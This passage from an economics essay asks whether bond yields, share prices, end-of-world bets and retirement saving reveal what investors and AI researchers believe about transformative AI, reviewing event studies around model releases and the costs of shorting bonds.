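| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ. A rank correlation is better evidence. The authors compared the ranking of the 30 releases by how far the forecast moved with their ranking by how far yields moved. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 unrelated ones. For ten-year TIPS over the shorter window, it was 0.61, so yields tended to fall most when the forecast date moved earlier by the most. The corrected p-value across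 all the bonds was 0.003. Over the longer window, the correlation for ten-year TIPS was only 0.22, and the corrected p-value was 0.441.

The result for the shorter window is the best evidence in the paper that yields respond to AI itself. An unrelated event that coincided with some releases could also lower yields, but it is less likely to lower them in proportion to how much each release impressed forecasters. The result also held with controls for stock market volatility, the tone of economic news and surprises in economic data, although only longer-term yields then fell significantly.

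Still, if good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, and yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. The authors suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 encouraging releases, but also by 0.5 points around the 13 disappointing ones. This evidence is weak because nearly all of the movement came from the earliest releases. The forecast had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room left to rise.

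The lopsidedness is also a problem for anyone who trusts markets, because investors who learn from experience should not be repeatedly surprised in the same direction. Releases came about every three weeks in 2025, so a trader who had noticed the pattern could have bought long-term bonds before the next one. A 10-basis-point fall in yield raises the price of a 20-year bond with a single final payment by about 2%. If enough traders had bought early, the pattern would have disappeared.

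In the September 2025 version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi wrote that they had expected unusually large moves around releases, but in no consistent direction. For the 15 releases from 2023 and 2024 that they analysed in that version, the moves were no larger than usual, and only their direction was unusual.

### What the fall would mean in a simple model

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the rate formula given earlier to infer beliefs from the fall in yields. Their δ is the yearly chance of any extreme outcome that makes money worthless, so it covers unlimited abundance as well as extinction. They applied the formula to forward yields for loans that start ten years after a release, when AI might have had time to affect growth.

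If investors lower μ, their estimate of long-run growth, or δ, forward yields fall by the same amount for loans of any length. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth lowers yields more on longer loans, because investors who are unsure of the growth rate are less sure how rich people will be after 20 years than after ten. The authors found that forward yields fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, and that the fall barely depended on the loan's length, so they concluded that uncertainty played little part.

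The remaining explanations are lower expected growth and a lower chance of extreme outcomes. With γ at 2, each percentage point of growth adds two points to the yield, so a fall of 0.098 points could mean that expected annual consumption growth fell by 0.049 points. It could also mean that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points, or that both fell by smaller amounts.

Added up over 30 releases, these figures imply that investors lowered their expected yearly growth by 1.47 percentage points, or their yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points. To lower that chance by 2.93 points, they must have started with at least that much, and a yearly chance of 2.93% amounts to 59% over 30 years. By the long-bond formula, such a belief would have added about three points to the 30-year real yield. That yield was only 1.42% in January 2023, so without the belief it would have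 been about −1.5%. The total makes sense only if news between releases kept pushing the same beliefs back up, which would be a strange way for investors to learn about AI.

The estimate is also unstable. The September 2025 version of the paper put the fall at 0.208 points per release, more than twice the later figure.

The paper does not insist on this interpretation. It calls the effects surprisingly large, and its model assumes that people can insure one another against every risk, which they cannot. It says it is natural to consider other explanations, including workers' fears for their wages, saving by wealthy owners, and safer government debt.

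If good news about AI made the US government more likely to repay its debt, insurance against an American default should become cheaper when new models are released. Its price mostly moved no more around releases than around random dates. But Kung and colleagues attribute most of the effect on bond yields to lower expected inflation and a smaller premium for long-term lending, neither of which default insurance would reflect. The test therefore counts against only a narrow version of their argument, in which yields fall because default becomes less likely.

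### Comparing Treasuries with TIPS

One reassuring explanation for the fall in yields is that each release may persuade investors that extinction is a little less likely. Andrews and Farboodi found a way to check whether a change in the chance of extreme outcomes could explain the whole fall.

Suppose an ordinary Treasury bond due in 20 years would cost $40, and an inflation-protected one $60, if investors saw no chance of an extreme outcome that makes money worthless by then. If they see a 20% chance of that outcome, both bonds lose a fifth of their value and cost $32 and $48. If a new model's release lowers their estimate to 10%, the prices rise to $36 and $54. The ordinary bond costs two thirds as much as the inflation-protected one in all three cases, because the extreme outcome would make both worthless.

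Ordinary Treasuries gained value relative to TIPS around releases. The gain was marginally significant for bonds with maturities of nine years or more and more clearly significant for the longest ones. Something besides the chance of extreme outcomes must therefore have changed. The obvious candidate is lower expected long-run inflation, since inflation erodes only the payments on ordinary bonds.

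The comparison doesn't show that the chance of extreme outcomes stayed the same, and anything that affects only one kind of bond can distort it. For example, TIPS are harder to resell than ordinary Treasuries, so a stronger preference for bonds that are easy to sell would also raise the ratio.

The authors conclude from all their results that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because releases move the prices of assets that have no direct connection with AI. The falls in yields are too small to support that conclusion by themselves. An investor who thought that AI would lower inflation by a tenth of a percentage point a year, or make central banks slightly more willing to cut rates, would also pay more for a Treasury bond after an impressive release.

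### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all the models in these studies are closed, meaning that the companies don't release the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample runs from late 2022 to August 2025 and includes 24 closed releases and 23 open ones, the latter mostly from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

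Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. The p-values were 0.01 or lower for the fall, 0.04 to 0.08 for the rise, and below 0.01 for the difference between them. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. Yields on 30-year TIPS moved in the same directions but by only 7 to 10 basis points, and several of those estimates were not statistically significant. Expected inflation, which fell around closed releases and rose around open ones, accounts for much of the remaining movement in Treasury yields.

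Bond yields moved in different directions around open and closed model releases, which is a serious difficulty for inferring AI timelines from them. Open and closed models use similar technology, and Björkegren found that Metaculus forecasts shifted in much the same way around both. If yields moved because investors expected transformative AI sooner, they should have moved in the same direction each time.

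Investors may instead care about who will use the technology. Open models allow many companies to build their own AI systems, and these companies may have to borrow to do so, which would push yields up. A closed model might concentrate the gains in a few firms that can pay for their own investment. Björkegren offers several such explanations without choosing between them, and says the release dates may simply have coincided with other market movements.

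The difference could be due to chance, because Björkegren also divided the releases in four other ways and found no consistent difference. These comparisons were between strong and weak models, models near the frontier and those further behind, releases that shortened forecasts and those that lengthened them, and Chinese open models and others. Still, a p-value below 0.01 would remain statistically significant after correcting for about five comparisons.

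The comparison by forecasts contradicts the main finding of Andrews and Farboodi, who saw yields fall only around releases that shortened the forecast. When they added Meta and DeepSeek, bringing their sample to 44 dates, yields still fell around releases that shortened the forecast, but the result was less significant. Both studies find that yields fall around closed releases, but this is not independent confirmation, because they examine largely the same models over the same years.

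### Narrower windows

Many estimates of the natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) used the same releases to examine whether news about AI had caused this rise. They used four daily estimates of the natural rate, each based on the short-term real rate that bond prices imply for the period between five and ten years ahead, after removing the extra return investors demand for risk.

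For each of 26 AI release dates up to September 2025, they counted only the change from the day before to the day after, a window of three trading days, and then added these changes together. They did the same for 52 pieces of news about the federal budget and for the Federal Reserve's policy meetings. The table shows how much the natural rate changed, in basis points, between its low point in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025.

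| Days counted | Average of the four estimates | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +116 | +96 to +147 |
| Around budget news | +23 | +17 to +34 |
| Around AI releases | −28 | −35 to −23 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −23 | −39 to −6 |

What investors learned on AI release days therefore can't explain the rise, and neither can the other two kinds of news. The authors call the increase a puzzle. They add that beliefs about AI may change more gradually, through company earnings calls, rumours and everyday use, in which case a study of release dates would miss most of the change.

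They also criticise the long windows that Andrews and Farboodi used, because unrelated economic news is more likely to move yields during a longer window. But short windows work only if investors understand a new model almost at once. That did not happen with R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Nvidia's shares did not fall sharply until a week later.

The choice of window matters because much of the fall in yields comes before the release. In Andrews and Farboodi's main results, yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before it. Early access could explain some of this, but two or three weeks is longer than the one week METR had with GPT-4.5. In an earlier version of their paper, which used fewer releases and a simpler method, the fall began only two to five days before the release. Long windows are necessary if bond traders hear about models weeks in advance. Otherwise, such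 windows pick up yield changes that have nothing to do with the release.

A smaller fall appears in the three-day windows. In Christensen and Rudebusch's figures, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by an average of 1.29 basis points on each of the 75 days in those windows, or a little under 4 basis points per release. That fall is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. Kung and colleagues found that the ordinary ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days around 17 releases.

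Yields fell similarly around Federal Reserve meetings while rising on most other days, so AI may not be the reason they fell around releases. Andrews and Farboodi had partly anticipated this objection. When they drew their random comparison dates only from Federal Reserve meetings, the fall in long-term bond yields around encouraging AI releases was still unusually large. It was also unusual when they drew the dates from inflation reports, employment reports or Treasury auctions.

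Christensen and Rudebusch suggest that investors may be pricing in the views of Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, who argues that AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, holds the opposite view and has raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity. A trader who expected Warsh's policy to prevail could buy bonds after an impressive model release without expecting 30% growth or extinction. But Christensen and Rudebusch found no support for this explanation in surveys of expected inflation.

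Some of the release dates are disputed. Christensen and Rudebusch moved the release of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 30 January 2025 to 11 December 2024, citing Google's record of changes. Andrews and Farboodi had used the December date in their 2025 version. They also moved xAI's Grok 1.5 from March to May 2024 between versions of their paper. With only 30 dates, a few such decisions could affect whether a borderline result is significant.

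### Why share prices barely moved

If a new model changes what investors expect from the whole economy, it should also affect share prices, especially those of AI companies. Andrews and Farboodi looked at the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and at Nvidia, which supplies chips to several AI labs. Apart from brief periods early in the window, both moved much as they did around random dates, whether the release had shortened or lengthened forecasts.

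Lower interest rates and lower expected growth could have had offsetting effects on the S&P 500, but that explanation is hard to accept for Nvidia, which should gain from faster AI progress.

The test may also be too weak to detect a reaction. Suppose Nvidia's shares typically move by 3% a day. Over 61 trading days, random moves of that size add up to about 23%. Averaging over 30 separate windows would reduce this to about 4%, but the windows overlap, so the true figure is larger. An average gain of several percent could easily go undetected.

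Comparing companies removes much of this noise, because anything that moves the whole market affects all of them. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models, to measure how fast AI use grew each week from January 2024 to April 2026. They sorted companies by exposure, meaning how closely their share prices had followed that growth. Over five-day windows around the release of frontier models, shares in the most exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjusting for other known differences between shares, the gap was 0.9%, which was statistically significant only by the looser standard.

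The most exposed companies also outperformed the others by about 0.34% a week when there was no frontier release, so not all of the 1.7% is a reaction to the releases. But the remainder suggests that shareholders respond to new models, and that an index such as the S&P 500 hides the response by combining winners with losers. Shareholders can trade this way if they have an opinion only about which companies will gain from AI at the expense of others. Retailers were the most positively exposed industry in the OpenRouter data, and an investor can expect AI to help shops sell more without expecting it to transform the economy.

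## Whether investors who expect transformative AI soon have reason to trade on it

The argument from interest rates works only if bond prices reflect what the best-informed people know, so those people must have a reason to trade on that knowledge. Chow and colleagues estimated the profit available if investors were badly underestimating AI. When the group's essay appeared, private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasuries, and each one-point rise in yields would have cut the value of those bonds by about 4%. A three-point rise would therefore have cost the holders about $2 trillion, or at least $1 trillion if only bonds with more than ten years to run had fallen.

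Investors who expect transformative AI soon have reason to trade on it only if the trade pays out while money is still worth having. If they expect it to, the potential profit is so large that at least some of them would probably try to collect it.

### A bet that pays too late

Suppose Dana knows that AI will make money worthless in 2032, either because everyone will be dead or because everyone will have all they want. Long-term bonds are then worth far less than they cost, and she could bet that their price will fall. But if other investors never agree with her, the price will stay high until 2032 and she will make nothing from the bet.

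With most mispriced assets, an investor can profit by holding the asset until it pays out. Suppose a company's bond sells for $60 because investors wrongly expect bankruptcy. If Dana knows that the company will repay $100, she can buy the bond and wait, whatever other investors think. With a bet on AI, she can't profit by waiting, because whoever holds the position on the last day gets nothing for it. She also can't sell it to someone equally well informed. That buyer would pay nothing for it the day before the last day, so an informed buyer would also pay nothing the day before that.

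An investor who correctly expects transformative AI soon may benefit most from spending more, which hardly affects interest rates. The world saves roughly $30 trillion a year. A billionaire who spends an extra $200 million a year reduces that by less than a thousandth of one percent, while ten million people who each saved $10,000 less would reduce it by about 0.3%. On this view, long-term yields depend far more on what tens of millions of ordinary savers believe than on what the few better-informed people do.

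Chow and colleagues point out that borrowing avoids part of the problem. Someone who correctly predicts transformative AI in 2032 and takes out a loan due in 2040 gains whether or not anyone else changes their mind. They suggest that philanthropists with short timelines borrow now to pay for work on AI safety.

Lenders are hard to find, because banks rarely lend for 15 years without security to a person who plans to spend the money. A large owner of long-term bonds can get the same effect as borrowing by selling the bonds and spending the proceeds. But many of these owners are pension funds and insurers, whose managers owe people payments in 2050 and can't decide for those people that the payments won't matter.

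### Being paid before the event

Dana doesn't have to hold her position until 2032. If other investors adopt her view in 2029, yields will rise, and she can close the position then and have three years to spend the profit. Chow and colleagues rely on this when they recommend betting on higher rates. They could add that anyone who bets against a price needs other people to change their minds eventually.

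Usually, though, an event changes other investors' minds, such as a company repaying its bond or promised profits failing to appear. No event can settle whether extinction is coming while there is still time to collect on the bet, so Dana has to predict when arguments and warning signs alone will persuade other investors. Professional traders have an extra reason not to bet on extinction, because they may lose their jobs if they are wrong and won't live to receive a bonus if they are right.

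The essay accepts that the bet fails if AI kills everyone overnight, before investors notice. It argues that refusing the bet for this reason requires believing that an AI takeover would be very sudden and doubting that markets would see it coming. That is a fair description of what refusal requires, but some people hold both views.

Explosive growth is a much easier case. If the economy grows by 30% a year and people value spending logarithmically, an extra dollar is still worth 77% as much after one year of the boom as before it, and 46% as much after three. Growth that fast would be hard to miss, so yields should jump within the first year or so, and Dana could collect her winnings while they were still useful.

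Dana could also be right about AI and about other people's opinions, and still be wrong about yields. To predict yields, someone who foresaw the pandemic in January 2020 would also have needed to foresee how central banks would respond. Long-term real yields sank below zero and then rebounded. AI's effect on yields could be just as hard to predict. If workers' fear for their wages outweighs everything else, as in Maresca's second model, yields could fall even as all investors came to expect transformative AI, and Dana would lose money.

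Informed traders have reason to correct bond prices only if they expect enough other people to agree with them in time for the trade to pay off. A low long-term yield is reasonable evidence that these traders do not expect an obvious boom or a disaster with years of warning, but it is poor evidence about whether they expect sudden extinction.

### What the trade costs

A trader can bet against a bond by selling it short, which means borrowing the bond, selling it, and later buying one like it to return. The trader gains if the price has fallen by then.

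The simplest bond for this purpose is an inflation-protected one that makes a single payment after 30 years. If its yield is *y*, each dollar of the payment costs e^(−30*y*) today. A sudden rise of two percentage points in the yield multiplies the price by e^(−0.02 × 30), or 0.55. The bond loses about 45% of its value, and a trader who had sold $100 of it short gains about $45.

The gain is smaller if the rise takes years, because the price of such a bond climbs towards the final payment as the payment date approaches. The trader loses money on that climb but earns interest on the cash from the sale. The table starts from the 30-year real yield of 3.28% in early December 2026. It assumes the cash earns 2% a year above inflation, after the fee for borrowing the bond. That is roughly in line with the two-year Treasury yield of 4.86% that EconoTimes reported. Gains and losses are in constant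 dollars per $100 of bonds sold.

| Years held | Yield ends two points higher | Yield ends unchanged | Yield ends two points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$45 | $0 | −$82 |
| 5 | +$39 | −$7 | −$84 |
| 10 | +$29 | −$17 | −$85 |
| 15 | +$14 | −$29 | −$86 |

Waiting for the yield to rise costs less than one might expect. If the yield could either rise by two percentage points within five years or stay where it is, the trade would break even if the chance of a rise were about 16%. But yields can also fall, and over five years a two-point fall would lose an investor about twice as much as a two-point rise would earn.

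The trader could also be forced to close the position before yields rise. The bond's lender will demand collateral, and more of it if the price goes up. A fall of one percentage point in the yield raises the price by 35%. A trader who has put up $30 for each $100 of bonds, and has nothing to add, must then buy the bonds back at a loss, even if yields rise sharply the following year.

Private investors can instead buy funds that take the short position for them. Chow and colleagues calculated that one of these, which aims to gain three times what long-term Treasuries lose, would return 162% if yields rose by three percentage points. They called this return "mouth-watering", which it would be if yields rose that much within a year. If the rise took ten years, the return would be about 10% a year, close to the long-run return on American shares.

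Such funds also reset every day, so they lose money when prices merely fluctuate. If bonds fall by 10% one day and recover fully the next, the fund gains 30%, then loses a third of its value, and ends up 13% below where it started.

For someone in Dana's position, a fixed-rate mortgage may be the best way to short bonds. She has in effect sold the bank a long-term bond, and the bank can't demand more collateral when yields fall. But the value of her house limits how much she can borrow.

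### A short position from January 2023

Some people did make this bet. Chow and colleagues mention Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had written publicly about being short 30-year government bonds.

Suppose an investor read the essay in January 2023, decided that the market was wrong, and sold $100 of the 30-year single-payment bond short. The average yield that month was 1.42%, according to FRED. By 2 December 2026 the bond had about 26 years left. If its yield matched the 30-year yield of 3.28%, its price after inflation had changed by a factor of

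e^(30 × 0.0142 − 26.1 × 0.0328) ≈ 0.65.

The investor was therefore about $35 ahead, assuming the cash from the sale only kept up with inflation. If the yield had risen to 3.28% immediately, the gain would have been $43. Ordinary TIPS pay interest before they mature, so their prices change less when yields change. A short position in a fund of long-term TIPS would have gained closer to $25.

Timing mattered a great deal. The investor was $26 ahead by October 2023 but only $11 ahead by September 2024. Someone with the same opinion about AI who opened the same position in October 2023 would have been down $20 eleven months later. If they had $15 of collateral and no more to add, they would have had to close the position. Someone with enough collateral to keep it open would have been $13 ahead by December 2026.

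A short seller earns the same amount whatever made the yield rise, so the profit doesn't show that the investor was right about AI. If federal deficits and expected rate increases caused the rise, the investor was lucky. Someone who was worried about government borrowing and had never thought about AI would have earned the same $35. If only changing beliefs about AI had moved the yield, and had raised it by half a percentage point, the gain would have been about $7.

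The position's overall profit was more likely due to luck, because yields fell on average in the weeks around model releases. The position therefore tended to lose money when there was news about AI and make it back at other times. An overall loss would have been no easier to interpret, since a recession could have pushed yields down while AI advanced on schedule.

Shares would have been a better investment than a bet on rising yields. The S&P 500 rose 90%, from about 3,840 at the end of 2022 to 7,292 in early December 2026 (Lange, 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). After inflation, the gain was roughly two thirds, before dividends. An investor could have done both, because brokers accept shares as collateral. The danger is a crash in which share prices and yields fall together, as they did in November 2026.

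The availability of a better trade is also a problem for the third premise. People who know a lot about AI can buy shares in companies they understand without having to predict what the Federal Reserve will do. Their knowledge could affect a chip company's share price years before it affects the price of a Treasury bond.

### Cowen's challenge to the pessimists

Tyler Cowen, an economist who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, has repeatedly asked people who predict an AI catastrophe whether they are short the market. If they aren't, he suspects they don't quite believe what they say.

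The journalist Tom Chivers objected that AI will most likely make the economy boom, which makes shorting shares a terrible idea, and that there is a smaller chance it kills everyone, which makes shorting them useless. Cowen replied, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), that Chivers could own shares and also spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options with a strike price far below the market price. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, the strike price, until a certain date. With the S&P 500 at 7,300, for example, the right to sell it at 5,000 within a year is cheap, because it pays nothing unless the index falls by almost a third.

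Cowen's proposal to buy put options addresses several difficulties of short selling. Buyers can lose only what they paid, so nobody can force them to close their positions early. Cowen also argues that many catastrophes would begin with a period of alarm, during which the options would pay out well before anyone died.

Whether a pessimist should accept the offer depends on how likely that period of alarm is. Suppose $10,000 of puts would pay $200,000 in a crash. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and thinks one in five such catastrophes would begin with a crash, should add about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a payout, which makes the options worth about $400 more. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction, and thinks half of such catastrophes would begin with a crash, should add about 3.3 points, which is worth roughly $6,700. Unless puts are already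 badly overpriced, the second person should probably buy some. Cowen's challenge is a good one for people who expect a visible slide into disaster within a few years, but it has little force against Chivers.

Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, gave an answer similar to Chivers's. People worried about AI safety believe that AI will become enormously capable and that this might kill everyone, and for an investor the first belief matters more. They had mostly advised Yglesias to buy, starting with Nvidia. He found it a little embarrassing that their view was so hard to distinguish from optimism.

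Cowen refuses to count such purchases as evidence, because a person can be completely wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares. That is true of an index fund, but Yglesias also knows people in the AI safety world who recommend call options on index funds, which give the right to buy at a fixed price, in this case one far above today's. These options expire worthless unless the market rises very fast, so their owner is risking money on a belief about the future as clearly as the owner of a put is.

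Whether someone owns puts is an unreliable sign of pessimism about AI. An investor who bought them in October 2026 because data centres looked overbuilt would have profited from the November sell-off without having considered extinction. Someone who owns none may expect a boom, expect sudden extinction, think the options too expensive, or have no brokerage account.

### Bets that pay the pessimist first

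Someone who bets that the world will end soon can't spend winnings paid after it does, but the other bettor can solve this by paying in advance. The pessimist then spends the money before the predicted end and repays a larger sum if the world survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, that AI outside human control would not end the world before 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 up front. If Caplan wins, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date.

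Doubling money after inflation in 13 years takes a real return of

2^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 5.5% a year.

Caplan gave the same figure, 5.5%, and described the bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below it. If he could have earned that much elsewhere, he would have had no reason to lend to Yudkowsky.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how Yudkowsky's deal with Caplan differed from any other loan, and whether anyone would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed the same amount at 2% above inflation, he would have owed about $129 in 2030 instead of $200. The end of the world would have cancelled that debt too, so the ordinary loan would have been the better deal however likely he thought doom was. Someone paying 15% above inflation on a credit card would owe about $615 on the same amount by 2030, and would be better off taking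 Caplan's money even if they thought doom was impossible.

Caplan's side of the bet is similarly uninformative. If his alternative was a safe investment at 1% above inflation, it would have grown to about $114 by 2030, and it would have been as worthless as the bet if the world ended. So however likely he thought doom was, the bet was the better choice on average as long as the chance of Yudkowsky failing to pay in a surviving world was below 43%. Caplan called the worry about AI "fanciful", a far stronger opinion than the bet required.

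Yudkowsky explained another motive in the comments. He said he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and had proposed this one half as a joke, to use Caplan's luck to help humanity survive. The stake was only $100, and he warned that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

Years later, Greg Colburn accepted the same arrangement for a larger sum. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports paying Colburn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the same date in 2030. The later start raises the implied real interest rate, which would be about 12% if six years remained. A borrower with access to ordinary credit would need a better reason to accept that rate than to accept 5.5%.

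Such bets can't easily grow large enough to influence markets. The optimist has to trust that someone who expects the world to end, and so has good reason to spend freely, will still have the money in 2030. The pessimist's reputation is enough security for a $100 bet, but for $100 million the optimist would want collateral. If the pessimist has to lock away $200 million to receive $100 million, the bet gives them no extra money to spend in the meantime.

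People who disagree about fast growth can bet on it without paying in advance. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet made in August 2026 on whether inflation-adjusted US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, of which Ho put up $200,000.

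At those odds, the two sides break even if the chance of fast growth is 20%. If people are 15% richer when the bet pays, and value spending logarithmically, the winnings are worth about 13% less to them and the break-even chance rises to 22%. So anyone who took the fast-growth side purely for the money should put the chance above about a fifth, and anyone who took the other side should put it lower. The bet shows people's beliefs much more clearly than a bond yield does, because the contract specifies the event and a government deficit can't trigger a payout. But it covers only the good outcome, so someone who thought AI was far more likely to kill everyone by 2033 than to make them rich would have had no reason to join MacAskill's side.

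## Whether people who expect disaster or abundance save less

Few people bet on transformative AI, but nearly everyone with a salary has to decide how much of it to save for retirement. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone or make everyone rich before then seems to have little reason to save.

Wong (2025) reported in the Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gave Wong similar reasoning but allowed for a better outcome. He expected everything to be automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if humans were still alive.

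Soares had not changed his mind a year later. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that he still has the 401(k), a tax-favoured American workplace retirement account, from his time as an engineer at Google. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

Soares's retirement account is weaker evidence than his explanation of it. He left Google in 2014, and nobody can pay new wages into a former employer's plan, so those contributions would have stopped whatever he believed. His decision not to save elsewhere is some evidence of his beliefs, but it reveals little about when he expects a catastrophe. Americans usually pay a 10% penalty for withdrawing money from retirement accounts before the age of 59½. Someone in their thirties who refuses to contribute must doubt that the money will be useful in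 their sixties, and a catastrophe in 2045 would justify that as well as one in 2030. His behaviour has also stayed the same for a decade in which AI, and most people's forecasts about it, changed enormously.

Other people in the field are spending their savings. The Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026), in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*, translated a Business Insider report by Rob Price on how AI workers are preparing for the future. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he has less money each year than the year before. Another person found it hard to imagine leaving their money untouched until they were 60, when the world would be so different. Spending savings is more striking than failing to add to them, but people who leave well-paid technology jobs often draw on their savings for a while, whatever they expect from AI.

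The same report describes a safety researcher, under the pseudonym Henry, who sees about a 50% chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He gives a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. He also planned a shelter against engineered diseases, with three years of food, for less than $10,000. The donations leave him less for old age. The food is a kind of saving, but it is useful only in a future where most people are in danger and he survives.

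Elon Musk reached Soares's conclusion from the opposite expectation. On a podcast in January 2026, he told listeners not to save for retirement in 10 or 20 years because "it won't matter". According to *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Musk expects AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030, and robots and cheap energy to give everyone an income that buys whatever they want. This is a stated belief rather than one revealed by his choices, and as the richest person in the world, he will be comfortable in old age whether he is right or wrong.

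Many people who follow Musk's advice not to save will not be acting on a belief about AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of American adults had enough emergency savings to cover three months of expenses. Bank balances alone cannot distinguish people persuaded by Musk from people who have no money left to save.

### People who keep saving

Journalists have good reason to write about a researcher who has stopped saving for retirement but not about one who pays into a pension every month, so the published cases can't show how common it is to stop saving.

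A poll of Business Insider's newsletter readers after Musk's remarks gives a little information about the public. *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that, of roughly 200 respondents, about 94% said they would stick with their savings plans and 6% said they were not worried about retirement and would let AI handle it. If the respondents had been a random sample, the true share of non-savers would probably be within about three points of 6%. But they chose to answer, they read a business newsletter, and few of them are likely to build AI for a living. The poll also had no separate answer for people who save more or slightly less because of AI, so they count among the 94%.

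In November, Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on LessWrong, a forum where many users expect transformative AI soon, and asked whether anyone had cut their saving or started working less. Both replies argued against doing either. StanislavKrym wrote that people who expect AI to create a permanent underclass have a reason to save, because saving would help them stay out of it. Ustice was being more careful with money than before, and wrote that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years still needs a plan for the other 20%.

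Two forum replies don't show how many people agree. The second argument is also weaker than it sounds. Ignoring interest, a 35-year-old who would normally save 20% of a steady income until 65 could stop for two years and make up the missing sum by saving about 21.4% for the remaining 28. A short break is so easy to make up that someone who really expected to die within two years might as well take it. Keeping a job, or at least the ability to get one, is the plan that matters for the other 20%.

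### Why capital might matter more after AI

StanislavKrym's worry about an underclass is based on an argument about what people will have left to sell. Today, money often can't buy the best work because talented people are scarce and hard for outsiders to recognise, and many care more about a project than about pay. Blue Origin, the rocket company Jeff Bezos founded, had more money than SpaceX for most of its history and still fell far behind.

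If AI can do almost any job, anyone who can pay for the computing power can run as many copies of the best system as they want. Capital (data centres, factories and the money that pays for them) can then replace labour nearly everywhere. Owners of capital can get more done, while people who live on wages lose both their income and their bargaining power. Maresca's wealth race, in which capital determines each household's share of AI labour, is a formal version of this idea.

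On this view, money would still be useful in a world of abundance. Even a very productive economy has limited land in pleasant places, and as long as many owners trade, there will be prices. Governments could pay everyone a basic income, but they would depend less on their citizens' work and taxes, so citizens would have less power to demand one. People in countries without AI companies to tax might get very little.

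In *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, Schrager (2026) accepted much of Musk's optimism but rejected his retirement advice, arguing that AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics. Schrager owns shares in an index fund and described them as a bet on AI making Americans richer. An optimist of this sort would see a good forecast for AI as a reason to own more capital.

The case for saving is strongest for someone who wants enough to live on through a difficult decade, and much weaker for someone who hopes an extra $10,000 of shares will secure a place among the powerful. For a sum that small to matter, control of the future would have to depend on wealth, and people a million times richer would have to keep respecting everyone else's property. Voters might tax large fortunes or restrict what money can buy before then. And if AI makes food, medicine and transport much cheaper, people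 will need less capital than they do today for the same standard of living.

### One arrival date and several savings rates

An example shows how much these possibilities affect the best amount to save. Elena is 35, earns 100 a year after tax and has no savings. Without AI, she would work until 65, live on a state pension of 40 a year and die at 80. Her utility is logarithmic in spending, she values future spending as much as present spending, and her savings earn nothing above inflation. Her income over the remaining 45 years totals 3,600, so her best plan is to spend 80 a year, which means saving 20% of her wages.

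Now suppose that if transformative AI comes, it comes on her 45th birthday. There are four possible outcomes:

- Everyone dies.
- Everyone can have whatever they want, so money is worthless.
- Elena loses her job for good and gets 20 a year from the government, but her savings keep their value.
- Nothing much changes, and she carries on working until 65.

Elena chooses the yearly saving *s* for the next ten years that maximises

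10 ln(100 − *s*) + 35*j* ln(20 + 10*s*/35) + 35*n* ln((2,600 + 10*s*)/35),

where *j* is the probability of losing her job and *n* the probability that nothing much changes. The first term covers the ten years before her birthday and the other two cover the 35 years after it. Extinction and abundance have no terms of their own because her savings make no difference in either.

| Extinction | Abundance | Job loss | No great change | Best savings rate |
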